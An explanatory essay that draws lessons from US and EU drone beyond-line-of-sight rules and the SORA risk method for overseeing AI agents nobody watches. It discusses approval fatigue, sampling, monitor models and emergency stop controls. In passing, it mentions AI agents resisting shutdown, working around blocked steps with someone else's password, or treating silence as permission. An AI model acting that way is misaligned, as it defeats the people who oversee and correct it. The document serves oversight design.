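# Lessons from drone beyond-line-of-sight rules for overseeing AI agents that humans cannot watch

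## How drones came to be approved for flight out of sight

Beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight means flying a drone that the pilot cannot see with the naked eye. A company that wants to deliver parcels by drone or inspect a long power line usually needs to fly this way. The United States and the European Union ordinarily require someone to keep the drone in sight, but regulators in both places grant exceptions with conditions meant to make up for the lack of a person watching. These include limits on how many people live under the route, equipment that detects other aircraft, and a way to stop a drone that is out of control.

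People who use AI agents have a comparable problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, and agents now take far more actions than anybody can watch. Aviation regulators have spent more than a decade working out what to require when a drone flies out of its pilot's sight. Some of their answers may be useful for AI agents, but others depend on facts about drones that have no parallel in software.

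### What the pilot's eye did

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, finalised Part 107, its rule for small drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg), in 2016, according to *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*, a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens. The 2022 text of the rule (FAA, 2022) requires visual line of sight (VLOS) for the whole flight, with no aid to vision except corrective lenses. This is so that whoever is watching can know where the drone is, tell its attitude, altitude and direction, look out for other air traffic and hazards, and determine that the drone does not endanger anyone's life or property.

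A pilot who can see the drone can spot other aircraft, notice people below, tell when the drone drifts, and act on what they see. The American list does not include acting, but it is central to the European definition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main regulation on flying drones, defines VLOS as continuous unaided visual contact that allows the pilot to control the flight path and so avoid aircraft, people and obstacles. It defines BVLOS only as any operation that is not VLOS.

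A pilot watching a drone may notice hazards that no one listed beforehand, such as smoke or a child running onto the field. The instruments that replace the pilot's eyes tend to detect a narrower range of hazards. A receiver that picks up radio signals from other aircraft, for example, will not detect the child. So a regulator that allows flight out of sight has to identify everything the pilot did by watching, and may well miss something.

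Watching by eye never worked especially well, though. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) assumes that an observer cannot detect air traffic more than about two nautical miles (3.7 km) away. When the observer and the pilot are different people, a warning should take less than 15 seconds to pass between them. Watching also requires more people as the number of drones grows. Under Part 107, the FAA bars a person from flying or observing more than one drone at a time, so flying fifty drones at once takes at least fifty people.

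### The American route: waivers, and a rule that is still a proposal

Congress first told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes a phased approach that included a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020. For flights out of sight, the FAA relied on waivers from the line-of-sight rule in Part 107, deciding each operator's request individually. It had approved 657 waivers by August 2025, for companies such as Amazon and for major utilities, according to Transport Topics, which called the process cumbersome. Deciding case by case makes sense while nobody is sure which conditions matter, but less so when hundreds of companies want to do much the same thing.

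On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a standing rule that would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine but is not yet law. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including payload, flying at no more than 87 knots and generally below 400 feet, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Operators would have to use detect-and-avoid systems, which are equipment and procedures for finding and avoiding conflicting air traffic. They would also need the FAA's approval for the area where they fly and have to use access-controlled sites chosen in advance for their flights, as the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains.

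The proposal has two tiers of permission, an operating permit and an operating certificate. A permit would allow drones of up to 55 pounds and a fleet of up to 100, Supply Chain Dive reported. The FAA would divide land into five categories by population density, and Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS* notes that permit holders could fly only over the three sparsest. Flights over the two densest would require a certificate, and large open-air gatherings would stay off limits.

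Two other changes would alter who is responsible for safety. Pillsbury adds that the operating company would have to make sure its staff were properly trained, and that there would be no individual pilot certificate. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards the FAA has accepted, instead of going through the traditional process of type certification, in which the regulator itself approves an aircraft's design. DLA Piper describes this declaration as an obligation on the manufacturer, but the FAA would still rely more on what companies tell it while letting their drones fly out of sight.

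In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposed rule and a further 16 months to issue the final one. The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024, by almost eleven months. The second falls on 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, since 10 July. When the FAA filed the rule there, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that its substance was not yet public. The final rule may differ from the proposal, particularly on right-of-way between aircraft, because the FAA reopened public comment on that subject in January 2026.

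### The European route: three categories

The European Commission sorts drone operations by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no advance permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the surface, keep a safe distance from people, and drop nothing. The pilot must keep it in sight, with narrow exceptions for drones that follow their pilot and for flights with an observer beside the pilot.

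An operation that breaks any of these conditions normally falls into the "specific" category, which covers most flights out of sight. The operator assesses the risk, proposes measures to reduce it, and asks the national authority for an authorisation. For certain standard scenarios, the operator can instead declare that it will follow a fixed list of measures. An operator that has earned a light UAS operator certificate may also have the privilege of flying without a fresh authorisation.

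The "certified" category is the closest to ordinary aviation and requires a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed pilot. An operation falls into this category if it involves flying over crowds, carrying passengers, or carrying dangerous goods that could seriously harm bystanders in an accident, or if the authority finds that nothing less would control the risk. Flying out of sight is not enough by itself, because the category depends on how much harm an accident could do, and the absence of a watcher is one factor in that judgement.

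### SORA and the target level of safety

For the specific category, EASA recommends a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), now in version 2.5. All of its requirements are meant to achieve a target level of safety, which is the rate of deaths or mid-air collisions per flight hour that an approved operation must stay below. For people on the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. For aircraft, it is fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, mainly in uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps them apart. EASA justifies these targets on the grounds that drones should pose no more risk to third parties than manned aviation does, since society evidently accepts that level.

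SORA has ten steps. The applicant describes the operation (step 1) and uses the drone's size and speed and the population density to find the ground risk class, a score for the danger to people below (step 2). Measures that protect those people can then lower the score (step 3). Next, the applicant finds the air risk class, a grade from a to d for how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft (step 4), lowers it if limits on where or when the drone flies justify that (step 5), and shows how the drone will avoid the aircraft it still meets (step 6). The ground and air risk classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI and represents how much confidence is required that the operation will stay in control (step 7). The applicant then establishes how strongly the drone must be confined to its area, given who is in neighbouring areas (step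 8), and how thoroughly the operation must meet each of 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link (step 9). Finally, the applicant compiles the evidence in a portfolio for the authority (step 10).

At many of these steps, EASA grades a safety measure on how well it works and on how good the evidence is that it works. The measure's robustness is the lower of the two grades, so an excellent parachute with poor evidence gets a poor grade.

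Arithmetic links the target to the SAIL. The rate of deaths is roughly the rate at which operators lose control of drones multiplied by the chance that each loss of control kills someone. If that chance is one in 100, the operator may lose control no more than once in 10,000 hours to stay under one death per million hours. Over emptier land, where the chance is one in 10,000, the limit would be once in 100 hours. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the same drone faces heavier demands over a city than over a forest. EASA calls the SAIL itself "not quantitative" and uses it to decide what the applicant must do and prove.

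SORA also gives some idea of how much difference watching makes. A drone with a final ground score of 3 in class c airspace is rated SAIL IV when flown out of sight, and EASA itself must verify the design. If the pilot keeps the drone in view, EASA lets the applicant lower the air class by one, to b. The SAIL then falls to II, and the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies. The watched flight also needs no detect-and-avoid system, because EASA accepts the pilot's eyesight as a way of avoiding traffic in every class of airspace. Observing the people below earns a separate credit of one point on the ground score, which in most cases corresponds to about a tenfold reduction in risk.

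Watching the drone makes much less difference to the result when the danger on the ground dominates. With a ground score of 6, the same drone in the same airspace is rated SAIL V whether or not anyone is watching, unless the applicant also earns the ground credit. All of these credits rest on an assumption that crews who can see will notice and react, not on measurements of how often they do. Still, the credits put watching on the same scale as other safety measures. It has a stated value, and an applicant who gives it up can compensate in other ways.

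SORA's target is manageable because it leaves out many kinds of harm. It counts deaths because, as EASA argues, a death is well defined and hardly ever goes unreported. Privacy, data protection and security are outside its scope. Damage to critical infrastructure needs its own assessment, and national authorities concerned about cybersecurity or financial loss have to address them separately. These omissions are defensible for drones, since the main danger from a falling object is that it will hit somebody. They are awkward for AI agents, which can cause the excluded kinds of harm by deleting a database, leaking a file or sending money to the wrong account. There is also no obvious equivalent of the flight hour for expressing these harms as a rate.

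### Why nobody watches everything an AI agent does

A chatbot leaves it to a person to act on its answers, while an agent edits files, runs programs, sends messages and fills in forms itself. An action is unwatched if no person sees it before or while it takes effect. It is still unwatched if somebody reads a log of it the next morning, though the log may help them find out what went wrong.

Many agent actions go unwatched partly because agents act so quickly. Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds, and a person needs thirty seconds to understand one well enough to object. That single agent would keep six reviewers busy. A deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agents to work) with a hundred of them would need six hundred reviewers, and would gain little by using agents. These numbers are made up, but it is hard to choose realistic ones that would let reviewers keep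 up. Drone operators are also moving toward larger numbers. Part 107 allows each person one aircraft, and the proposed permits under Part 108 would allow a company a hundred.

Long tasks make agents even harder to oversee. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work in large teams as well as alone. Whether a step is sensible can depend on what happened hours earlier. A reviewer who checks halfway through and sees an agent delete a folder cannot tell whether it is removing its own temporary files or destroying someone's work. A drone pilot has an easier job, because a glance at the sky shows most of what matters at that moment.

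In European drone law, the European Commission defines an "autonomous" operation as one in which the pilot is unable to intervene, and it defines flight out of sight separately. A drone that is out of sight may still have a pilot at a screen who can order it home. Similarly, a deployer may be unable to watch an agent's actions but still able to halt it, provided that something alerts the deployer to trouble in time. Being unable to watch an agent is therefore a different problem from being unable to stop it, and the two may need different remedies.

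Each thing a pilot does by watching a drone has a rough counterpart in overseeing an AI agent. Other aircraft correspond to the other people and programs using the same systems, and people below correspond to anyone who would be harmed if the agent went wrong. Drift corresponds to departing from the task, and intervening means stopping the agent or undoing what it did. Regulators have found conditions that let a drone fly without anyone watching it. Which of those conditions actually replace watching, and do they also replace it for an AI agent?

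## What being in control means when nobody is watching

The conditions that replace a pilot's view of the drone are meant to keep the operation in control. Under EASA's definition, which doesn't require anyone to see the drone, an operation is in control when the crew can manage the situation so that nobody on the ground or aboard a crewed aircraft is in immediate danger.

### Normal, abnormal and out of control

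In normal operation, the crew follows the operator's standard procedures. The operation becomes abnormal when those procedures no longer suffice but nobody is in immediate danger yet, for example when an engine is losing power or a backup has taken over from a failed part. The crew still has control, though with less margin, and must try to return to normal operation as soon as it can. It uses contingency procedures that the operator has worked out in advance, which succeed if they either restore normal operation or end the flight safely. If a delivery drone lands early in an empty field under such a procedure, the crew has stayed in control even though the parcel was not delivered.

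The operator loses control when no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or when the outcome depends largely on luck (EASA's word is "providence"). The crew then uses emergency procedures to try to regain control or, failing that, to limit the harm until the flight ends. A separate emergency response plan covers the aftermath, such as getting an ambulance to the scene.

EASA counts an unplanned flight termination as a loss of control even when the drone comes down inside its approved area and hurts nobody. This strictness matters because SORA works by limiting how often operators lose control. An operator that counted only flights in which someone got hurt would notice a bad drone much too late.

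Whether an operation is normal, abnormal or out of control depends on whether someone has prepared a suitable response to what went wrong and whether it works. Seeing the drone may help a crew notice a problem sooner, but an alarm on a screen may do the same.

### What watching bundles together

A pilot who watches a drone also knows how the flight is going, can usually intervene, and is responsible for the outcome. Once the drone is out of sight, one of these can be true without the others, which is easy to overlook while the drone is in view.

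A pilot can be well informed without watching the drone. EASA describes flights in which the pilot cannot see the drone but controls it directly throughout, with observers providing a continuous picture of the surrounding airspace. Telemetry, the data a drone sends back on its position, speed and battery, tells the pilot about the drone itself, often more precisely than eyesight.

European rules distinguish automatic from autonomous flight by whether the pilot can intervene. An automatic system carries out predefined processes in support of the crew, while the pilot monitors the drone's course and can change it at any time. Under the European definition, a crude drone that follows a fixed track with no radio on board is autonomous, although in everyday usage the word suggests a machine clever enough to make its own choices. Even a very sophisticated drone is not autonomous if its pilot can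 override it.

EASA accepts that a highly automated drone may need so little from its pilot that it can operate without allowing the pilot to intervene. This is compatible with a definition of control based on what the crew can manage only if managing a flight includes preparing for it, because a crew that cannot intervene has to manage the flight before take-off. EASA's definition of contingency procedures does include those that a drone carries out by itself in autonomous flight.

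### Three flights

Suppose a pilot is watching a small drone from fifty metres away when a motor dies. The pilot knows what is happening but may be unable to keep the drone in the air. EASA gives loss of propulsion as an example of a failure that contingency procedures cannot fix, and it lets the crew begin emergency procedures at once, without waiting for the drone to reach the edge of its area. The pilot can shout to people below or release a parachute, which may save someone, but the operation is out of control even though the pilot can see the drone.

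Suppose a drone inspecting a pipeline thirty kilometres away loses its radio link. Nobody can see it, receive data from it or intervene. But before the flight, the operator uploaded a procedure for the drone to follow automatically if the link failed, which is one of the pre-flight checks in EASA's template for an operations manual. The drone climbs to a preset height, flies home and lands. The flight is abnormal, but the operator keeps control of it, even during the several minutes without a link.

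This holds only as long as the preset route suits the conditions. If a rescue helicopter has started working along the route home and the drone cannot detect it, whether the two collide may depend on luck. The operator has then lost control by EASA's definition, even though the drone itself has not changed. With a working link, the pilot could have rerouted the drone. Preparation can therefore replace intervention in situations the operator anticipated, but intervention is still useful in others.

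One person supervising twenty delivery drones on a map has information about all of them and can intervene in any of them, but not in several at once. Suppose each drone needs help about once every two hours, and each problem takes three minutes to fix. That makes ten problems an hour, which would keep the supervisor busy only half the time. But if the problems arise at random, there is nearly a 40% chance that another will start while the supervisor is still dealing with the last one. The new problem then has to wait, so the supervisor cannot intervene in every drone "at any time".

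On EASA's application form, operators state how many drones each pilot may fly at once. EASA's guidance also tells them to keep the workload low enough that staff can follow the procedures, and suggests checking this with, for example, the Bedford Workload Scale, a simple rating scale developed for pilots. Assessing workload seems better than fixing a ratio of drones to pilots, since twenty drones over farmland may need less attention than three over a harbour.

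### Who answers for a flight without a pilot

In Europe, the operator names one remote pilot in command, even when several pilots share the work. That pilot is responsible for conducting the flight safely, and the operator is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. The pilot's responsibility becomes hard to justify as automation increases, because it makes little sense to blame a pilot for a course that nobody could have changed.

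The FAA's proposed Part 108 would eliminate the individual pilot certificate. The operating company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for the safety and security of its flights, while flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air. The supervisor could be responsible for a flight without knowing it was taking place.

It makes sense to hold the company responsible because it chooses the drones, the routes and the number of flights per coordinator, so it can correct the causes of an accident that a coordinator can only react to. The risk is that the coordinator is still blamed, as the last person who could in theory have pressed a button. Holding someone responsible doesn't stop a drone that has gone wrong, but it gives them a reason to prepare and to fix things afterwards.

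### Approving what an agent does

For AI agents, the closest thing to keeping a drone in sight is having a person approve each action, because the person sees the action before it takes effect and can refuse it. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before it runs a command or changes a file. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. If someone approves an action without reading it, nobody is watching that action, even if the log records a human approval.

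The most detailed figures on what users do instead come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, the service through which other businesses build on its models. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

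Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but the interruption rate measures how often people intervene, not how closely they pay attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply set harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In about 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. These numbers could come from users who follow every step or from users who glance at the screen every few minutes.

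The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 540 actions in a 45-minute turn. These figures predate the current models, which take on much longer tasks. People used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, and it seems unlikely that many of them read every command.

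On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the actions, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Harder tasks tend to take more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. Less intervention doesn't necessarily mean worse results. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

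Anthropic concludes that policymakers should ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But aviation regulators, who don't sell drones, have come to a similar view about flights beyond line of sight. Software is unusually easy to oversee, as Anthropic points out, because people can test code before they release it. Overseeing agents the same way could be much riskier in medicine or finance, where checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it.

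### Monitoring by sample or by another model

A deployer that gives up approving each action can still find out what its agents do, for example by having staff read a sample of sessions. If staff read one session in twenty, and the same mistake occurs in twenty sessions, they have about a 64% chance of reading at least one of those sessions. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn about agents' habits, but staff have only a 5% chance of reading any given session, and they usually read it after the fact.

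A second AI model can monitor an agent by reading every action, which no human staff could practically do. If the deployer makes each action wait for the monitor's approval, the monitor can also block it. The actions are still unwatched in the sense used here, because no person sees them.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published seven principles for companies that use AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that he wants no model to check its own work and no audit to depend on the model under review. He also wants every meaningful action to leave a record that people can read and nobody can tamper with. Nadella argues that a company remains responsible for what it deploys, whatever assurances the model provider gives. This gives the deployer much the same role as the operating company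 under the proposed Part 108.

### The power to stop

Nadella wants an emergency brake that always lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Under the European test for drones, an agent with such a brake would not be autonomous, however long it worked alone, because a person could intervene. Constantin adds that Nadella wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. A brake that works only if the model cooperates would be much weaker.

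In September 2026, Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and opened it to public consultation. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the draft would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways that people can understand. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The draft therefore records what Microsoft wants from future models and is not evidence of how any model behaves now.

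A model that does not resist shutdown makes an external brake more dependable, and the brake is still there if training fails to produce such a model. Neither helps much unless someone knows when to use the brake. The supervisor of twenty drones has a map with alarms, and a person overseeing a hundred agents with a stop button needs something equivalent.

### What counts as abnormal for an agent

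Errors are part of an agent's ordinary work. A coding agent may run a test, see it fail, change the code and run it again dozens of times. By SORA's reasoning, the work becomes abnormal when the agent can no longer follow its standard procedures but nobody is in immediate danger. For example, a password may have stopped working, or the database may hold ten times as many records as the instructions were written for. The agent's contingency procedure might be to ask a person, or to undo its changes and end the task.

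The deployer does not want the agent to find another way past the obstacle, because that could lead to situations nobody has prepared for. Reuters reported that Microsoft's draft code would require a model to treat any violation of the code as a failure, a provision meant to address concerns that AI can go to dangerous lengths to accomplish a task. Under such a rule, an agent that gives up and reports the missing password has done better than one that finishes the job with someone else's password. The same reasoning applies to a drone that lands early without delivering its parcel.

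Under SORA, a drone that strays from its planned flight area into the margin around it is always in an abnormal situation, so the crew does not have to judge whether it is. A deployer can set similar limits for an agent, such as a spending limit, a time limit or a list of systems the task should involve, and treat crossing any of them as abnormal. But EASA notes that things can also go wrong inside the planned area, and an agent can likewise misunderstand its task while staying within every limit.

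EASA recommends that operators list the outside systems a flight depends on and write down how each could deteriorate, how the crew would detect it, and what to do. Satellite navigation, for example, can fail completely or drift. A deployer could make the same kind of list for an agent that uses a payment service. The service might go down, which is obvious, or it might confirm payments late, so that an agent that tries again will pay twice.

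Someone or something then has to declare the situation abnormal, and often the agent does so itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, which is normal work. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, which are closer to what SORA means by an abnormal situation.

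At least some of the alarms for an AI agent need to come from outside it, because an agent that has misread its instructions may well apply the same misreading when it judges whether anything is wrong. A drone's battery gauge, by contrast, works whether or not the autopilot has made a mistake. Anthropic recommends training models to recognise when they are unsure, which is useful, but it also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

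Agents also need an equivalent of the drone's lost-link procedure. Suppose an agent stops at two in the morning to ask whether it may delete some old accounts, and nobody answers. It could wait, continue with parts of the task that do not depend on the answer, or restore the original state and stop. It should not treat silence as permission, because that would defeat the purpose of asking. Any of the three options may be sensible, depending on the task, but the deployer should choose one before the agent starts.

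### Whether it is safe to stop midway

Cutting a drone's motors in flight makes it fall, and stopping some agent tasks halfway can also do harm. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases may have deleted them from one but not yet written them to the other. An agent stopped during maintenance may leave a hospital's booking system switched off. An agent may also have handed parts of its work to other agents, which will carry on unless the order to stop reaches them too.

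Anthropic's figures can make this look easier than it is. Only 0.8% of the actions in its API sample appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. More importantly, Anthropic could examine the actions only one at a time and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they formed. Even if each step in moving the records is reversible, a half-finished move can leave a business unable to look up its customers.

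Programmers have a partial remedy in the database transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A deployer can similarly design longer tasks with points where the agent can stop and leave everything in working order. An order to stop would then normally mean "carry on to the next safe point", which may be seconds away. This would be a contingency procedure. Halting the agent instantly would be an emergency procedure, justified when another few seconds of activity would do more harm than an unfinished job. Nadella's brake should offer both, and the person using it needs to know which is which.

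Under EASA guidance, a drone operator shows that its contingency and emergency procedures are adequate through flight tests in an area with little risk to others, a simulation it has proved valid, or other means the authority accepts. Where the authority requires the highest level of assurance, the flight tests should cover everything the drone may do in flight, or be more demanding. A deployer could test an AI agent in a similar way, and more cheaply, by running it on a copy of the real systems, stopping it at hundreds of different moments, and checking what it has left behind each time.

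## Ground risk: who is exposed if control is lost

Any operator that flies enough will eventually lose control of a drone, so an applicant under SORA has to work out who would be underneath when that happens. Keeping drones away from people makes an unnoticed problem less likely to kill someone, though it doesn't help the crew notice problems the way a pilot watching the drone might.

### The ground risk class

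The applicant starts with a table that sets the drone's size and top speed against the population density below. These are EASA's scores for the three smallest sizes of drone, measured by their largest dimension, such as the wingspan:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
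| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Controlled ground is an area the operator keeps clear of anyone not involved in the flight. If a drone's size and speed fall in different columns, the applicant uses the column with the higher scores.

A drone one metre across that flies at up to 25 metres per second (90 km/h) scores 4 over scattered homes, with fewer than 500 people per km², and 5 over a suburb with fewer than 5,000. Each row allows ten times as many people as the one above, and each column allows for a crash that strikes about ten times as much ground as the one before, so one point generally means a tenfold increase in risk.

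The ground risk assessment uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to fly, even if the operator promises to fly slower. EASA explains that a drone out of control may not stay slow.

This first score does not depend on whether anyone is watching the drone. It did until version 2.5, according to the change record in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). In that version JARUS, the international group of aviation authorities that developed SORA, moved line of sight from the table to the measures that can lower the score afterwards.

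### Which ground counts

The applicant adds a margin around the planned route for contingency manoeuvres, then a buffer on the ground where a drone that has lost control should come down. The score covers all three areas. Under the simplest rule, the buffer's width equals the drone's flying height, so a drone at 100 metres needs another 100 metres on each side.

The most densely populated part of this footprint determines the score. Suppose a route crosses nine kilometres of farmland with 40 people per km² and one kilometre of suburb with 4,000. The average is 436, which would give the one-metre drone a 4, but under EASA's rule it gets a 5. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, an article by the aviation consultancy Egis, says operators used to take the average. It reports that in Annex F, which sets out SORA's theory of ground risk, JARUS considers averaging better suited to crewed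 aviation, where the passengers are exposed for the whole flight. A person in the suburb is exposed only while the drone is nearby, and flying over farmland for the rest of the route doesn't reduce that person's risk.

Under this rule, the score depends on the size of the map's squares. Suppose 150 people live in a block of flats with nobody around it. On a map with 100-metre squares, the density there is 15,000 people per km² and the drone scores 6. With 200-metre squares, which EASA suggests for flights up to about 150 metres high, the density is 3,750 and the score is 5. The coarser map is arguably more realistic, because a failing drone travels sideways as it falls. Dronedesk's *SORA population density calculations*, a software vendor's guide, explains that JARUS models the possible crash sites as a circle whose radius is the height divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 208 metres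 for a drone at 120 metres.

A bigger problem is that census maps record where people live, which may not be where they are. EASA warns that such maps typically show commercial and recreational areas as unpopulated, even if they are crowded for part of the day. A better map is possible where the data exist. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) used figures for the people present at different times in a commercial and a residential district of Seoul, along with data on how much of each area buildings cover. The same airspace could then be acceptable at one hour and restricted at another.

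### From a score to a death rate

The model behind the scores multiplies four quantities:

Deaths per flight hour = loss-of-control rate × people per square metre × area struck in square metres × chance that a strike kills

The critical area is the ground on which a crashing drone would hit a person. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) gives it as 6.5 m² for drones up to one metre across. The area increases tenfold with each size class, reaching 65,000 m² for drones up to 40 metres across.

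For a small drone one metre wide, EASA assumes that it comes down at 35 degrees and that a person is 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide. The drone is low enough to hit someone over the last 2.6 metres of ground, across a strip as wide as the drone and the person together, or 1.6 metres. That strip covers 4.1 m², and a half-circle at the end adds 1.0 m², for a total of about 5.1 m². This is somewhat less than the 6.5 m² in the table. For larger drones, the formula also includes the distance the wreck slides before it is too slow to kill.

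An operator whose drone is large but light can claim a lower risk score by calculating the drone's critical area. In EASA's example, a drone 3.4 metres across belongs in the eight-metre column by width, but its critical area is only 62 m². That is below the 65 m² allowed for three-metre drones, so the operator may use the three-metre column, which lowers the score by one point.

JARUS assumes that every strike is fatal, so the table does not list the chance of death separately. The assumed loss-of-control rate depends on the SAIL. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment* (2024), from the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT), lists rates from one loss of control per 10 flight hours at SAIL I to one per million flight hours at SAIL VI.

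The one-metre drone's score of 5 allows it to fly over a suburb of up to 5,000 people per km², or 0.005 per square metre. At that density, an area of 6.5 m² contains 0.0325 people on average. Most of them are indoors, where a roof will stop a drone this small, so EASA takes a point off. This lowers the score to 4 and the number of people exposed to about 0.00325. On ground risk alone, a score of 4 leads to SAIL III, or one loss of control per 1,000 hours. Multiplying that rate by the number of people exposed gives 3.25 deaths per million flight hours, above the target of fewer than one.

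The suburb's figure of 3.25 is the same at the top of every band from the one that ends at 50 people per km² to the one that ends at 50,000, because each tenfold rise in density comes with a tenfold fall in the permitted loss-of-control rate. The emptiest band, under 5, has the same SAIL I as the next one up, so the figure at its top is only about 0.3. Within any band, the risk falls as density falls, so the example meets the target in a suburb with fewer than about 1,500 people per km².

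Some of the excess is deliberate. JARUS's *CasEx* (2023), the published code for the mathematics in Annex F, subtracts 0.3 from every score to compensate for conservative assumptions elsewhere. A whole point is a factor of ten, so 0.3 is a factor of about two. Allowing for it lowers the risk at the upper edge of EASA's published density bands from 3.25 times the target to about 1.6 times. Those bands end at 50, 500 and 5,000 people per km². CasEx uses bands that end at 25, 250 and 2,500, which would lower the risk further, to about 0.8 times the target.

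How much this matters depends on whether the other assumptions are as conservative as JARUS supposes. The assumption that anyone struck will die probably is, at least for light drones. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* gives a fatality rate of 8–10% for a 1.1 kg drone that falls from 20 metres. If that applied to the example, the risk would fall to about 0.3 deaths per million hours. But a heavier drone at 25 metres per second would hit much harder, and a map that misses a lunchtime crowd could underestimate the risk by enough to cancel out this margin. An operator can use the model to distinguish the risk over a suburb from the risk over a forest, but would be unwise to treat its results as accurate to within a factor of three.

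The target also limits risk per flight hour, so expected deaths can rise with the number of hours flown. A hundred drones that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 365,000 hours a year. At exactly the target rate, they would kill about one person every three years.

### Fewer people or a softer impact

An operator can lower the score by exposing fewer people. Sheltering lowers it by one or two points, and so do restrictions on where and when the drone flies. Observing the people below lowers it by one. Together, these measures can't bring the score below the one for controlled ground, which already assumes the area is empty.

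The alternative is to make the impact less harmful, for instance with a parachute or a body that breaks apart when it hits something. EASA gives one point for such a measure at medium robustness and two at high.

A route over few people reduces the risk without relying on any equipment to work when the drone fails. A parachute has to open at that moment, and whatever made the drone fail may also stop it from opening. For the two-point credit, EASA therefore wants to verify the design itself, even if the operation's SAIL is low. A parachute can also drift, so the operator has to recalculate the buffer, which may then cover more people.

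Adding up credits is valid only if each measure removes a different part of the risk. Flying at night, for example, reduces the number of people outdoors. If the operator has already taken credit for people indoors, it should not count the same residents again for flying at night.

JARUS removed emergency response plans from the list of mitigations in version 2.5 of its risk assessment method, SORA. Operators still need to have a plan, but it no longer lowers the ground risk class of their operation.

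### What an agent can reach

If control of an AI agent is lost, whatever its permissions reach is exposed, including accounts, data, money, and the people who depend on them, much like the people under a drone's flight path. A deployer can reduce this exposure by limiting those permissions, without understanding how the model works, just as a drone operator can choose an emptier route without improving the drone.

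The rule about top speed, which applies even if the operator promises to fly slowly, carries over well to AI agents. A deployer should judge an agent's reach by its permissions, not its instructions, because an agent that has gone wrong may no longer be following them. An agent told to read one customer's file, but holding a password to all 200,000, has a reach of 200,000 customers.

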